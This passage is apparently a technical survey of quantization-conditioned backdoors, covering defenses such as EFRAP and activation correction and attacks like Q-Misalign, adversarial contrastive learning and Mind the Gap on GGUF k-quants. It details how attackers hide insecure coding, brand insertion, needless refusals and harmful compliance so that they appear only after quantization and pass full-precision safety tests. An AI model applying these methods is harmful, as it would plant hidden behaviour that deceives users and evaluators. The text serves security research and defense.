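In *Purifying Quantization-conditioned Backdoors via Layer-wise Activation Correction with Distribution Approximation*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2024) began by examining how quantization affects individual neurons. They sampled 1,000 neurons from a ResNet18 with Ma's backdoor and ranked them by how much removing each one weakened the backdoor. They then compared the neurons' activations, or output values, before and after quantization. Quantization clearly shifted the activations of the neuron most important to the backdoor, most strongly on images with the trigger but also on clean ones. The activations of the least important neuron barely changed.

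A defender can therefore see traces of the backdoor without having the trigger, but the signal is too noisy to identify individual backdoor neurons. Li and colleagues note that the size of a neuron's shift does not exactly reflect its importance, and that some harmless neurons shift too.

Their defense, layer-wise activation correction, avoids this problem by correcting every neuron. It feeds sample images through the network and adjusts the weights of each quantized layer until its output matches the original layer's as closely as possible. This is nearly the same as EFRAP's second term, but EFRAP can only choose between the two allowed values on either side of a weight, while activation correction can move a weight further.

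An optional second part of the defense makes up for the lack of triggered images, which show the largest shifts. Many image classifiers contain batch normalization layers, which store the average and variance of the values that passed through them during training. The attacker's training images included triggered ones, so these statistics partly reflect the trigger. The defense slightly alters each layer's inputs to match the statistics. Against Ma's 8-bit attack, this lowered the average attack success rate only from 2.2% to 1.6%, but it made the results much more consistent between runs.

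The complete method, using 5% of the clean data and no labels, reduced attack success rates to 0.6–1.6% on CIFAR-10 and 0.4–2.1% on Tiny ImageNet, in tests with the same attacks and bit widths used for EFRAP. Its rates were as low as EFRAP's or lower in all 12 settings, but it used five times as much data. EFRAP kept about 2 percentage points more accuracy in the 4-bit Tiny ImageNet tests. Activation correction also worked against triggers that invisibly warp the whole image and triggers that differ from image to image.

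Li and colleagues tested their defense against one attack designed to evade it. They trained the backdoored network to keep its layer outputs similar before and after quantization, which should leave the defense little to correct. The backdoor worked 99.6% of the time without the defense and 1.7% with it. They tested this attack only on CIFAR-10.

### Which part does the work

The second defense closely resembles EFRAP's second term, output preservation, so it is unclear how much EFRAP's deliberate flipping contributes. The published ablations test the flipping term alone and both terms together, but not output preservation alone. Li and colleagues found that matching layer outputs was a sufficient defense by itself, and concluded that advanced quantization methods with the same goal are probably immune to the attacks known at the time.

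That immunity did not extend to later attacks. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* that GPTQ minimizes the same kind of output error. *Widening the Gap* describes a backdoor in language models that survives GPTQ.

EFRAP unexpectedly raised clean accuracy in all 12 of its main tests, in one case by almost 11 points. Its inventors suggest that the backdoor had been using some of the quantized network's limited capacity. Matching outputs probably also accounts for part of the gain by improving the quantization itself, since this activation correction raised the accuracy of 4-bit networks that had no backdoor, by 1.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.9 on Tiny ImageNet.

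### Limits of both defenses

EFRAP and activation correction both treat the full-precision checkpoint's behavior as correct, so they cannot remove a backdoor that is already active there. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense*, independently tested both defenses on CIFAR-10 with 1% clean data. Two 8-bit quantization-conditioned backdoors succeeded less than 2% of the time after either defense. Nine ordinary backdoors still succeeded 89% of the time on average after EFRAP and 81% after activation correction. A backdoor that pruning activates still succeeded 99% of the time after either defense.

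Later tests against quantization-conditioned backdoors have also given less uniform results. Yang, Tsai and Yu compared EFRAP and activation correction with their own method, QVec. The two existing defenses performed well in most settings, but Hong's 8-bit backdoor on VGG13 still worked 47.5% of the time after EFRAP, compared with 9.7% after activation correction. Both performed poorly against an image version of the 2024 attack by Egashira and colleagues in a 4-bit MobileNetV2 on Tiny ImageNet. The backdoor still succeeded 37–39% of the time, and clean accuracy fell from 32.6% to about 20%.

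Both defenses change how the model is quantized. EFRAP replaces the rounding step. Li and colleagues present activation correction as more flexible because it runs after quantization and can follow any quantization method, but it still produces different weights from the standard tool. Both defenses need the full-precision checkpoint and some sample images, so a user who has only a ready-made quantized file cannot apply them. They also add work for a user who normally quantizes a model by setting a flag.

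Departing from nearest rounding also makes the quantized model harder to check. Anyone with the checkpoint and the step sizes can repeat nearest rounding and confirm the result, whereas learned roundings look arbitrary. Chen and colleagues showed that a tampered quantization tool could start from a clean ResNet18 and choose rounding directions that planted a backdoor in the 4-bit version. The backdoor worked 87.8% of the time on CIFAR-10, and accuracy was within 0.3 points of normal quantization. At 8 bits it worked only 35.1% of the time, because smaller steps limit how far the tool can move each weight. Chen and colleagues suggest looking for weight differences larger than normal rounding would cause, but this test would also flag EFRAP's own flips, so EFRAP users have to trust the software that runs it.

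Language models pose a further difficulty because rounding errors can build up from token to token as well as from layer to layer. An image classifier processes an image once and returns a label, whereas a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and feeds each token back in as input for the next. A small error that changes one token therefore changes the input to every later step. *ReQOR* points out that neither defense was designed for errors that accumulate this way. This is an argument from their design rather than a measured failure, since *ReQOR*'s main comparison of defenses on four language models includes neither of them. The batch normalization step would not carry over in any case, because language models generally use other kinds of normalization that store no averages from training.

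## Language models attacked through simple rounding

In 2024, Egashira and colleagues adapted Ma and colleagues' two-step attack from image classifiers to language models with one to seven billion weights. Once quantized, their models write insecure code, advertise a brand or refuse harmless requests, without needing a trigger in the input. Many later attacks on quantized language models reuse the method, including Liu and Yan's attack on agents.

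The attack targets three data-free formats, LLM.int8(), NF4 and FP4, whose rounding an attacker can work out in advance.

### Planting the behavior and hiding it

The attack has three stages:

1. The attacker fine-tunes a pretrained model on examples of the malicious behavior. The resulting model misbehaves both at full precision and after quantization.
2. The attacker quantizes this model and computes the rounding interval of every weight.
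3. The attacker retrains the full-precision model to behave well. After each training step, any weight that has left its interval goes back to the nearest point inside it.

The second stage is simple arithmetic. Let a₁, a₂, … be the entries in a format's fixed list and M the largest absolute value in the weight's block. If a weight w rounds to M · aⱼ, its rounding interval runs between the midpoints on either side:

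M · (aⱼ₋₁ + aⱼ)/2 < w < M · (aⱼ + aⱼ₊₁)/2

For weights that round to 0.3 in the earlier 4-bit example, the interval runs from 0.25 to 0.35.

The third stage uses projected gradient descent. Ordinary gradient descent moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the training loss. The projected version adds a correction after each move:

w ← clip(w − η · g, l, u)

Here g is the slope of the loss with respect to the weight, η controls the size of the move, and l and u are the ends of the interval. The clip function leaves a number between l and u unchanged and replaces any other number with the nearer end.

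Suppose malicious tuning leaves a weight at 0.27, and the repair stage then raises it to 0.34. This changes the full-precision model, but the weight still rounds to 0.3. If the next step would raise it to 0.38, which rounds to 0.4, the projection returns it to just under 0.35. Because the same rule applies to every weight the attacker retrains, the quantized model after the third stage is identical to the quantized malicious model from the first, however long the repair runs.

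This works only if M stays the same, so the attacker freezes the largest weight in each block and lets no other weight grow past it. The attacker also freezes all weights that the formats leave unquantized, because changes to them would carry over into the deployed model.

Two optional features of these formats do not affect the attack. NF4 can save more memory by also quantizing the scales, but the attack leaves every scale unchanged. LLM.int8() switches to floating-point arithmetic where a layer's input contains unusually large values, but it still uses the rounded weights in those calculations.

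Egashira and colleagues compute the exact interval boundaries with the quantization libraries' own code, so they drop the penalty that Ma and colleagues used to discourage changes in rounding. They tested the attack with and without the penalty on StarCoder-1b, a small programming model. Adding the penalty raised the repair time from 1.4 hours to 41 hours and widened the gap in code security between the full-precision and quantized models from 53.2 to 56.9 points. Projection already fixes every rounded value, so the penalty should have had nothing to correct, and the wider gap may be due to chance. With neither projection nor the penalty, the repair also removed the malicious behavior from the quantized models.

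### One checkpoint for several formats

Each format has its own allowed values and divides weights into blocks differently, so the same weight has a different rounding interval in each. Egashira and colleagues compute the intervals for all three formats and keep the weight where the three intervals overlap.

For example, a weight of 0.27 might have an interval of 0.25 to 0.35 in a 4-bit format, where it rounds to 0.3, and 0.265 to 0.275 in an 8-bit format with smaller steps, where it rounds to 0.27. The weight then has to stay between 0.265 and 0.275 to keep both rounded values. The intervals always overlap because they all contain the weight's value from the first stage. The finished checkpoint converts to a different quantized model in each format, and all of them are malicious.

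An attack prepared for one format may not work in others. Dardini and colleagues used the three stages to make translation models confuse friend and enemy in military messages translated from English to Ukrainian. They prepared one version for INT8 only and tested it in other formats. On the translation model M2M100, this version swapped 86.4% of the relevant terms in INT8 but only 5.5% in NF4. On another model, NLLB-200, the rate fell from 84.0% in INT8 to 46.3% in NF4 and 5.1% in FP4, although NF4 and FP4 both use 4 bits. The attack can still work in NF4, since it swapped 85.0% of terms on M2M100 in that format in their main experiment.

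The full-precision translation models made none of these swaps, but Dardini and colleagues report that hiding the attack lowered translation quality by 5 to 6 points on the 100-point BLEU scale, a drop that a strict acceptance test could catch. Their messages were synthetic and followed templates, which may have made the swap easier to learn.

### Insecure code, a brand name and needless refusals

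Egashira and colleagues tested three kinds of malicious behavior. For insecure code, they used SafeCoder, an existing method that trains models to prefer secure programs to vulnerable ones. In the first stage they swapped the secure and vulnerable examples, and in the repair stage they used the method as intended. The training covered four common weaknesses in Python programs, such as letting a user's input alter a database query. A code analyzer then checked programs the models wrote for tasks prone to these weaknesses.

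The second behavior was mentioning McDonald's in answers to unrelated questions. The third was refusing harmless requests while giving a plausible reason. The researchers measured both on 1,500 ordinary instructions, counting answers that contained the brand name and using GPT-4 to identify refusals.

Each of these checkpoints covers all three formats. The table shows the share of outputs with the malicious behavior:

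| Behavior | Model | Unattacked, full precision | Attacked, full precision | LLM.int8() | FP4 | NF4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | StarCoder-1b | 35.9% | 20.2% | 76.5% | 74.3% | 73.4% |
| Insecure code | StarCoder-3b | 29.5% | 17.4% | 97.2% | 92.8% | 94.4% |
| Insecure code | StarCoder-7b | 21.9% | 22.9% | 87.3% | 80.7% | 83.9% |
| Insecure code | Phi-2 | 21.8% | 2.0% | 81.5% | 82.1% | 77.8% |
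| Brand name | Phi-2 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 43.4% | 35.7% | 45.3% |
| Brand name | Gemma-2b | 0% | 0.1% | 74.5% | 74.7% | 65.9% |
| Brand name | Phi-3-mini | 0.1% | 0.3% | 72.3% | 46.7% | 51.2% |
| Refusal | Phi-2 | 0.5% | 0.7% | 24.9% | 23.4% | 29.3% |
| Refusal | Gemma-2b | 0.2% | 0.7% | 25.9% | 39.1% | 30.5% |

Ordinary quantization does not explain these changes. In unattacked models, it raised the share of insecure code by at most 11 percentage points, refusals stayed at 5% or less, and the brand name almost never appeared.

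Three of the four coding models wrote more secure code at full precision after the attack than before it. A developer looking for a secure coding assistant would have had reason to choose the compromised Phi-2, which wrote insecure code only 2% of the time before quantization. The insecure programs may be harder to notice than the other two behaviors, because they can still do what the user asked. However, the 97% for StarCoder-3b applies only to tasks prone to the four chosen weaknesses.

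The quantized models stayed usable, though some scored lower on benchmarks. After quantization, a Phi-2 model that had been attacked to make it write insecure code solved 42–44% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, and scored 49–51% on MMLU. An unattacked Phi-2 scored 48–52% and 55–56%. The HumanEval scores of StarCoder-1b and StarCoder-3b hardly changed. Gemma-2b's MMLU score fell from 41.8% to about 36% at full precision, but fine-tuning on the clean repair data alone lowered it to 38.7%, so the attack accounts for only about half of the loss. A user could easily mistake drops of this size for the normal effects of fine-tuning and quantization.

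Phi-3-mini had gone through safety training, and Egashira and colleagues conclude that such training does not protect a model from this attack. The test is weak, since safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, not to avoid mentioning a restaurant.

### Why some attacks were weaker

The attack can fall short if the first stage teaches the malicious behavior poorly, leaving the quantized model only partly malicious, or if the rounding intervals are too narrow for the third stage to hide the behavior at full precision.

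The refusal attacks were limited by the initial tuning, which did not make the models refuse often enough. After quantization, the models refused only 23–39% of requests. The repair had worked, since the full-precision checkpoints refused less than 1%. The initial tuning also limited the brand-name attack on Phi-2.

The full-precision and quantized versions of StarCoder-1b differed by at most 56.3 points in how often they wrote insecure code, compared with 80.1 points for Phi-2. About three-quarters of the difference between the two models arose because full-precision StarCoder-1b still wrote insecure code 20.2% of the time. Egashira and colleagues attribute this to narrow rounding intervals, which averaged 0.00044 wide in StarCoder-1b and 0.00075 in Phi-2. But Phi-2 also had larger weights, and relative to the average weight, the intervals were about equally wide in both models, at roughly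 3%.

Comparing attacks on StarCoder-1b gives better evidence that interval width matters. When the attacker targeted FP4 or NF4 alone, whose intervals are wider, the full-precision model wrote insecure code only about 5% of the time. The rate was 16.0% when the attacker targeted LLM.int8() alone and 20.2% when the attacker targeted all three formats. Each quantized model's rate did not depend on the attacker's target, as the method guarantees. In Phi-2, even the overlap of all three formats' intervals left enough room to hide the behavior, and the full-precision rate stayed near 2% in every case.

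Egashira and colleagues suggest that developers could resist the attack by training models with smaller weights. Shrinking every weight by the same factor would also shrink the intervals by that factor, so this alone would probably not help. Reducing the few large weights that widen the intervals of all the others in their block would be more promising.

The attack also depends on predicting the rounding exactly. For GGUF k-quants, Egashira and colleagues later had to estimate the intervals. *Widening the Gap* reports that earlier attacks consistently failed on more sophisticated methods such as GPTQ. Even with a simple format, changing the weights before quantization can break the attack, for example by adding random noise or fine-tuning the model for a new task.

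### Q-Misalign and later fine-tuning

People who download a model often fine-tune it on their own data before quantizing it, which can push weights out of the intervals the attacker prepared. *Durable Quantization Conditioned Misalignment Attack on Large Language Models* (Dong, Li and Guo, 2025) presents Q-Misalign, an attack designed to survive this fine-tuning. It targets safety training, so that the model refuses harmful requests at full precision but complies with them once quantized.

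Q-Misalign follows the same basic sequence. The attacker first trains a chat model to comply with harmful requests. The attacker then repairs the model by making harmful answers less likely and training it to refuse instead, and includes ordinary questions to preserve its general abilities. During repair, projection keeps the weights within their intervals. Dong and colleagues also penalize differences between the quantized weights before and after repair, but this penalty should be zero whenever the projection works.

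The researchers tested three safety-trained chat models, InternLM2-Chat-1.8b, Gemma-1.1-2b-it and Llama-2-7b-chat. The attacked models complied with 0–6% of harmful requests at full precision and 90–97% after quantization. PAIR, an automated tool that rewrites prompts to get around a model's safety training, failed on all 50 harmful requests tried against the full-precision Llama-2. The quantized models still complied at least 95% of the time when given a safety prompt with worked examples.

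To make the attack last, Dong and colleagues choose which weights to change. They fine-tune one copy of the original model on harmful data and another on ordinary tasks, and for each weight they calculate

(w_harmful − w_original) / (w_ordinary − w_original)

A large ratio means that harmful training changes a weight much more than ordinary training does. The attack alters only these weights and freezes the rest. A user's later fine-tuning should mostly change the weights the attack froze, leaving the attack in place.

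The choice of weights helped the attack survive fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, a standard set of instructions and answers, the quantized InternLM2 complied with 65% of harmful requests, compared with 29% for the 2024 method. On Gemma, the rates were 53% and 13%. After fine-tuning on Dolly, another instruction set, they were 41% and 16% on InternLM2 and 56% and 15% on Gemma. The starting rates for the 2024 method match those reported elsewhere in the paper for Q-Misalign without the choice of weights, so the comparison probably isolates the effect of that choice.

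"Durable" is still too strong a word. Dong and colleagues followed InternLM2 through five passes over Alpaca and measured how often the quantized model complied with harmful requests:

| Passes over the data | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 method | 94% | 44% | 14% | 8% | 6% | 8% |
| Q-Misalign | 92% | 78% | 24% | 23% | 17% | 11% |

Q-Misalign had a large advantage after one pass of fine-tuning, but most of the attack's effect was gone after two. The results in the main comparison fall between the two. Users therefore can't assume that brief fine-tuning has removed a backdoor, although a long run probably will.

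The method also made the attack somewhat easier to detect. After fine-tuning, the full-precision models complied with 10–17% of harmful requests, compared with 3–12% for the 2024 method. Q-Misalign can target only one format at a time, so a user who picks a different format may avoid the attack. The attack also lowered the quantized models' scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Llama-2 scored 39–40% after the attack and quantization, compared with 44% for an unattacked quantized copy.

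### Adversarial contrastive learning

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks*, addressed the other weakness of the 2024 method, its modest success at making quantized models refuse requests or insert advertising. The earlier training only raised the probability of malicious answers. Adversarial contrastive learning (ACL) also lowers the probability of good answers to the same prompts. In the first stage, it minimizes

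max(0, α · L_m − β · L_b + c) + λ · L_m²

L_m is the model's loss on the malicious answer, and L_b is its loss on the benign one. A lower loss means that the model assigns the answer a higher probability. The constants α, β and λ balance the losses, and c is the required margin. The first term pushes the losses apart until the benign answer is less likely than the malicious one by that margin, then drops to zero. The second term continues to push up the probability of the malicious answer. In the repair stage, the two answers swap roles, and projection again keeps every weight within the overlap of the INT8, NF4 and FP4 intervals.

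Neither term is enough by itself. Song and colleagues tested them separately in the first stage of an advertising attack on Llama-3.2-1B. With only the first term, the attack never worked, because a model can satisfy it by making both answers very unlikely. With only the second term, the quantized models inserted the advertisement in 27–45% of answers, compared with 76–83% when both terms were used.

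They compared ACL with the 2024 method on four small chat models. The ranges below cover the attack success rates in the three formats:

| Model | Refusal: 2024 method | Refusal: ACL | Harmful compliance: 2024 method | Harmful compliance: ACL | Advertising: 2024 method | Advertising: ACL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 24–41% | 66–70% | 71–78% | 86–93% | 21–35% | 80–83% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 18–25% | 63–73% | 82–89% | 94–96% | 23–25% | 69–76% |
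| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27–39% | 74–86% | 89–94% | 97–98% | 19–27% | 84–92% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35–41% | 68–73% | 87–91% | 91–96% | 27–28% | 65–78% |

At full precision, the ACL models misbehaved less than 5% of the time in every case. ACL outperformed the 2024 method by 28 to 52 points on refusals and 38 to 74 points on advertising. The gains in harmful compliance were mostly below 13 points, partly because the 2024 method already succeeded most of the time.

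Gains that small may be noise. Because the code for Q-Misalign had not been released, Song and colleagues built and tested their own version by changing only the repair stage of the 2024 method. Repair cannot alter the quantized model, so these two older methods should have produced nearly the same quantized models, and their MMLU scores do almost match. Yet their measured attack success rates differ by up to 11.5 points, which gives a rough idea of the noise. Song and colleagues also credit the new repair loss with a slightly higher success rate after quantization, but the projection rules out such an effect, so this increase is probably noise too.

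They also scored harmful compliance generously. Any answer that contained none of a short list of refusal phrases counted as compliance, so nonsense would count too.

*ReQOR*, the November 2026 defense paper, reran all three attacks on four models, including three from Song's study, and used language models to judge refusals and harmful compliance. ACL had the highest average success rate after quantization for every model and behavior, but its strength was much less consistent. On Qwen2.5-3B, it made the quantized model refuse 33.6% of harmless requests, about half the rate Song and colleagues found. On Llama-3.2-3B, the rate was 95.1%, well above theirs. Q-Misalign was about as strong as the 2024 method in these tests, which did not include later fine-tuning.

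The same reruns suggest that stronger malicious tuning is harder to hide. After ACL trained models to comply with harmful requests, the full-precision Qwen2.5-3B still complied 14.9% of the time on average, and Qwen2.5-1.5B complied 9.3% of the time. With the 2024 method, both rates were 0%. One ACL checkpoint of Gemma-2-2B, prepared for INT8, complied with 66.7% of harmful requests before quantization, which an ordinary safety test would have detected. *ReQOR* excluded this checkpoint from the averages because of its high rate.

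## The attack on GGUF files

The 2024 attack depends on knowing exactly how far each weight can move before it rounds differently. An attacker can't calculate this for k-quants, the most widely used GGUF formats, and nobody had published a working attack on them before 2025. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira and colleagues showed that a rough estimate is enough for the attack to work.

They counted more than 70,000 k-quant models on Hugging Face. Patodiya cites an internet-wide scan that found 155,423 publicly reachable copies of Ollama. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined one file from each of 198 heavily downloaded GGUF repositories. Of these files, 154 were k-quants or I-quants, a related type that came under attack later.

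### How k-quants choose a scale

A k-quant divides the weights into superblocks of 256. Each superblock contains 8 subblocks of 32 weights in the 4-bit and 5-bit versions, or 16 subblocks of 16 weights in the 2-bit, 3-bit and 6-bit versions. The software replaces each weight w with a small whole number q, chosen so that

w ≈ q · scale + offset

Every subblock has its own scale and, except in the 3-bit and 6-bit versions, its own offset. The software finds them by a search:

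1. It calculates a starting scale and offset from the subblock's extreme values and rounds the weights, much as a simple format would.
2. It changes the scale slightly, rounds all the weights again, and uses regression to find the scale and offset that best fit the new whole numbers.
3. It keeps the new pair if the total error is lower, then tries another scale. Errors in large weights count for more.
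4. It rounds the scales and offsets themselves to save space, using factors that the whole superblock shares, and then rounds every weight one last time.

A 4-bit superblock takes 144 bytes, or 4.5 bits per weight, according to Modular's *block_Q4_K*. File names such as Q4_K_M give the bit width, and the last letter (S, M or L) indicates how many layers get a more precise format.

In NF4, one weight per block sets the scale, so an attacker can keep the scale constant by freezing that weight. In a k-quant, every weight in the subblock can influence the scale, so moving one weight can change how its neighbors round. In a simplified example adapted from *Mind the Gap*, two weights, −1 and 1, have to share one stored value. The value with the smallest average squared error is 0. If the attacker moves the weights to −0.2 and 0.4, both closer to 0, the best shared value becomes 0.1. The quantized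 model therefore changes even though each move reduced the error.

The earlier method fails under these conditions. Egashira and colleagues tried it on Qwen2.5-1.5B by freezing the extreme weights in each block and treating the remaining intervals as exact. McDonald's appeared in 0.1% of the Q6_K version's answers, no more often than in the full-precision checkpoint's. With their new method, it appeared in 50.1% of the Q6_K version's answers.

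### Intervals from the rounding error

The new attack keeps the three stages of the old one but changes how the attacker sets the intervals. After quantizing the malicious model, the attacker compares each original weight with its reconstructed value. The repair stage may then move the weight anywhere between the two. If weights of 0.27 and 0.34 both become 0.3, the first can rise as far as 0.3 and the second can fall as far as 0.3. Every permitted move reduces the rounding error, so the search will usually settle on the same values again, although the two-weight example shows that it sometimes won't.

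The attacker keeps the scales steady by freezing the subblocks that determine the superblock's shared factors, along with the largest and smallest weight in each remaining subblock. The attacker can still change about 76–82% of the weights.

The attack depends heavily on this freezing. In a test on Llama-3.1-8B, the Q5_K_M version mentioned the brand in 1.7% of answers when the attacker froze nothing. Freezing only the extreme weights raised this to 3.1%, freezing only the key subblocks raised it to 32.3%, and freezing both raised it to 84.6%. Egashira and colleagues moved the weights at random within their intervals to see how often the quantized values changed. Without freezing, 91.4% of them changed, and with both groups frozen, 5.3% did. The 6-bit version needs less freezing, probably because it has no offsets and a simpler search.

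Because the intervals are approximate, the attacker cannot guarantee that repair leaves the quantized model unchanged. Even with freezing, random moves changed between 1.7% (at 6 bits) and 15.1% (at 2 bits) of the quantized values. The malicious behavior evidently persists despite changes on this scale.

The attacker also has less room to hide the behavior. If weights are spread evenly across their exact intervals, their average distance from the reconstructed value is a quarter of the interval's width. The exact intervals were three to four times wider than the error-based ones in measurements on LLM.int8() and NF4, where both kinds are available, which roughly matches this estimate. When Egashira and colleagues prepared Qwen2.5-3B for LLM.int8(), the full-precision checkpoint wrote insecure code 26.5% of the time with error-based intervals and 12.1% with exact ones. The unattacked model's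 rate was 30.7%, so either checkpoint would have looked more secure than the original.

### One checkpoint for nine formats

Egashira and colleagues targeted nine k-quant types, from Q2_K to Q6_K, so that the attack would cover whichever GGUF version people download. These types use different mixtures of five bit widths, so each weight must stay within five intervals at once.

Error-based intervals for different formats rarely overlap beyond the original weight because each extends in only one direction from it. If a weight of 0.27 becomes 0.3 in one format and 0.26 in another, the two intervals meet only at 0.27 and the weight can't change. If the directions were independent, all five would be the same for only one weight in 16. In practice, only 4.2% of the weights could change, too few for a successful attack.

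The solution was to widen the narrow intervals. The attacker finds the largest rounding error in each subblock and multiplies it by a factor λ between 0 and 1 to get a target width:

- An interval at least as wide as the target stays the same.
- An interval between half the target width and the full target width grows on the side away from the reconstructed value until it reaches the target.
- An interval less than half the target width becomes one of the target width, centered on the original weight.

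The reasoning is that a weight with a small error lies near the middle of its true interval and has room on both sides. For data-free formats with evenly spaced values, Egashira and colleagues prove that widened intervals never extend past the exact ones. They have no such proof for k-quants, where λ trades freedom to move the weights against keeping the quantized values unchanged. Moderate widening left about 39% of the weights free to move, and random moves changed at most 8% of the quantized values. Full widening freed about 65% of the weights but changed up to 27% of the values. Those changes made the brand-name and refusal attacks fail, but the insecure-code attack still worked.

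### Results for code, advertising and refusals

The experiments covered Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, with the same three behaviors as in 2024. For each behavior, one Llama checkpoint targeted all nine formats. The table shows the share of outputs with the malicious behavior:

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Insecure code, unattacked | Insecure code, attacked | Brand name, attacked | Refusal, attacked |
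|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 28.5% | 0% | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| Q2_K | 53.0% | 76.9% | 25.1% | 26.6% |
| Q3_K_S | 40.6% | 88.7% | 23.9% | 21.1% |
| Q3_K_M | 34.3% | 72.7% | 57.9% | 24.6% |
| Q3_K_L | 31.7% | 75.0% | 62.1% | 31.7% |
| Q4_K_S | 22.8% | 55.6% | 79.1% | 24.0% |
| Q4_K_M | 29.9% | 63.9% | 77.1% | 23.4% |
| Q5_K_S | 24.8% | 63.3% | 85.9% | 22.6% |
| Q5_K_M | 27.1% | 67.4% | 82.7% | 22.1% |
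| Q6_K | 23.7% | 69.2% | 55.9% | 23.5% |

Unattacked quantized versions mentioned the brand in about 0.1% of answers and refused less than 1% of requests.

*Mind the Gap* reports in its abstract that full-precision and quantized behavior differ by 88.7 percentage points for insecure code, 85.0 for the brand name and 30.1 for refusals. These are the largest differences among the nine formats, and the smallest are 55.6, 23.0 and 19.5 points, respectively.

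The 88.7-point difference also overstates how much the attack worsened the quantized model. Of those points, 28.5 come from the repair stage, which made the full-precision checkpoint more secure than the original Llama, and 12.1 come from ordinary quantization to Q3_K_S, which makes Llama less secure even without an attack. The remaining 48.1 points are the difference between the attacked and unattacked Q3_K_S models. A user who tests the full-precision checkpoint and then runs the Q3_K_S file still gets the full 88.7-point drop in security.

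Preparing a checkpoint for one format at a time usually made the attack stronger. The quantized models then wrote insecure code 80–87% of the time, and the Q6_K version mentioned the brand in 80.5% of answers instead of 55.9%.

The paper's refusal results are inconsistent. In the appendix, four of the nine Llama formats refuse only 1.0–1.5% of requests. One of the four is Q3_K_L, the source of the 30.1-point gap. Those four rows have the same benchmark scores as the brand-name model, so somebody probably copied the wrong rows. The other five formats have the same refusal rates in both places, between 22% and 27%.

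### Why refusals lag

Egashira and colleagues do not explain why refusals are so much less frequent, but the intervals are probably not the cause. The behavior was well hidden in the full-precision checkpoint, and targeting a single format, which constrains the weights less, produced about the same refusal rates (22–29%). Weak initial tuning limited the 2024 refusal attack, and the GGUF attack used the same kind of training data, so it probably has the same weakness. If so, better initial tuning would help, as adversarial contrastive learning did in the simple formats.

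Another experiment supports this explanation. Egashira and colleagues trained four small chat models to comply with harmful requests once quantized, and a judge scored how harmful their answers to 300 such requests were. In Q4_K_M, the models gave clearly harmful answers to 75–94% of the requests, compared with 0–15% at full precision. Before quantization, the two trained Llama models were safer than the originals. An attack on k-quants can therefore change how a model handles requests, provided the training instills the change strongly.

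### Effects on ordinary performance

Benchmark scores would not have revealed the attack on the Llama checkpoints. At full precision, their MMLU scores were within half a point of the unattacked model's. After quantization, the insecure-code model scored within about a point of an unattacked copy on MMLU in every format. It scored 4 to 8 points higher on HumanEval, probably because the attack included extra training on code, and 2 to 7 points lower on TruthfulQA.

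The attack lowered benchmark scores more in some cases. When Egashira and colleagues targeted only Q4_K_M or only Q5_K_M on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the quantized model scored about 8 points lower on MMLU than an unattacked one.

### Formats on which the attack was weak

Egashira and colleagues conclude that a quantization method's complexity is not enough to protect it from attack, although the attack failed in some formats.

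The attack was weakest in low-bit versions of small models. The Q2_K version of Qwen2.5-3B scored zero on every benchmark with or without the attack, so it had no useful behavior to corrupt. Its 100% score for code security only reflects its inability to write working programs. At 3 bits, the same model mentioned the brand in 6–16% of answers, but ordinary quantization had already lowered its MMLU score by about 17 points. These formats weaken the attack by damaging the model, so they give users no practical protection.

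Better quantization could remove even this obstacle. llama.cpp can optionally use an importance matrix, statistics from sample text that change how much each weight's error counts when choosing a scale. Patodiya found that adding one raised the number of problems Qwen2.5-Coder-3B solved from zero to 76–113 out of 164 at three low-bit settings. However, the matrix also changes the rounding the attacker has to predict. Liu and Tsai found a record of an importance matrix in 62 of their 198 files. *Mind the Gap* tests k-quants without this option, so its success rates may not apply to those files.

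Differences between computers are a much smaller obstacle. Liu and Tsai showed that compiling llama.cpp for different processors can change the file it produces, but only 0.22% of the weights changed in their Q4_K_M test. The attack succeeded in that format even though random moves within its intervals changed about 12% of the weights.

Two methods outside GGUF provide a harder test of the conclusion. Egashira and colleagues applied error-based intervals to HQQ, which optimizes its rounding without sample data, and to GPTQ. With Qwen2.5-1.5B at 4 bits, the results were:

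| Method | Insecure code, full precision | Insecure code, quantized | Brand name, quantized |
|---|---|---|---|
| GGUF | 10.8% | 87.5% | 40.2% |
| HQQ | 11.6% | 87.0% | 1.3% |
| GPTQ | 4.0% | 57.4% | 1.1% |

HQQ and GPTQ almost completely stopped the brand-name attack, so the details of a quantization method can defeat a particular attack. But they did not stop the insecure-code attack, and a user cannot know which behavior an attacker chose. The conclusion therefore holds, although this experiment alone does not show that GPTQ is as vulnerable as GGUF.

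There is little independent evidence about the attack. Liu and Tsai report that a preliminary run of the published attack code on a model with half a billion weights did not produce a working attack. That model was smaller than any in the original study, so this one early attempt is weak evidence about larger models, but it suggests that the attack may take some effort to reproduce.

### Adding noise before conversion

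The only mitigation in *Mind the Gap* is adding random noise to the weights before quantization, a defense the 2024 study had already examined. It worked about as well for k-quants as for simple formats, but only with the right amount of noise, which differed between models.

For Qwen2.5-3B, noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 reduced the rate of insecure code from 91–93% to 23–26% in the 4-bit to 6-bit formats, slightly below the unattacked model's full-precision rate. Noise of 0.0001 left the rate at 75–82%. For Llama-3.1-8B, noise of 0.0001 was enough to reduce the rate to 3–16% in the same formats, and 0.001 began to reduce the model's general performance. At 0.01, neither model could write working code.

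Egashira and colleagues found these noise levels by trial and error and have no method for choosing one in advance. They tested the noise only on the insecure-code attack, and not against an attacker who had prepared for it.

Noise has to be added before conversion, so whoever makes the GGUF file has to add it. People who download the finished file can't detect the attack by repeating the conversion, because an honest conversion of the attacker's checkpoint produces the same malicious file, as Liu and Tsai point out.

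## The outlier attack on GPTQ, AWQ and GGUF I-quants

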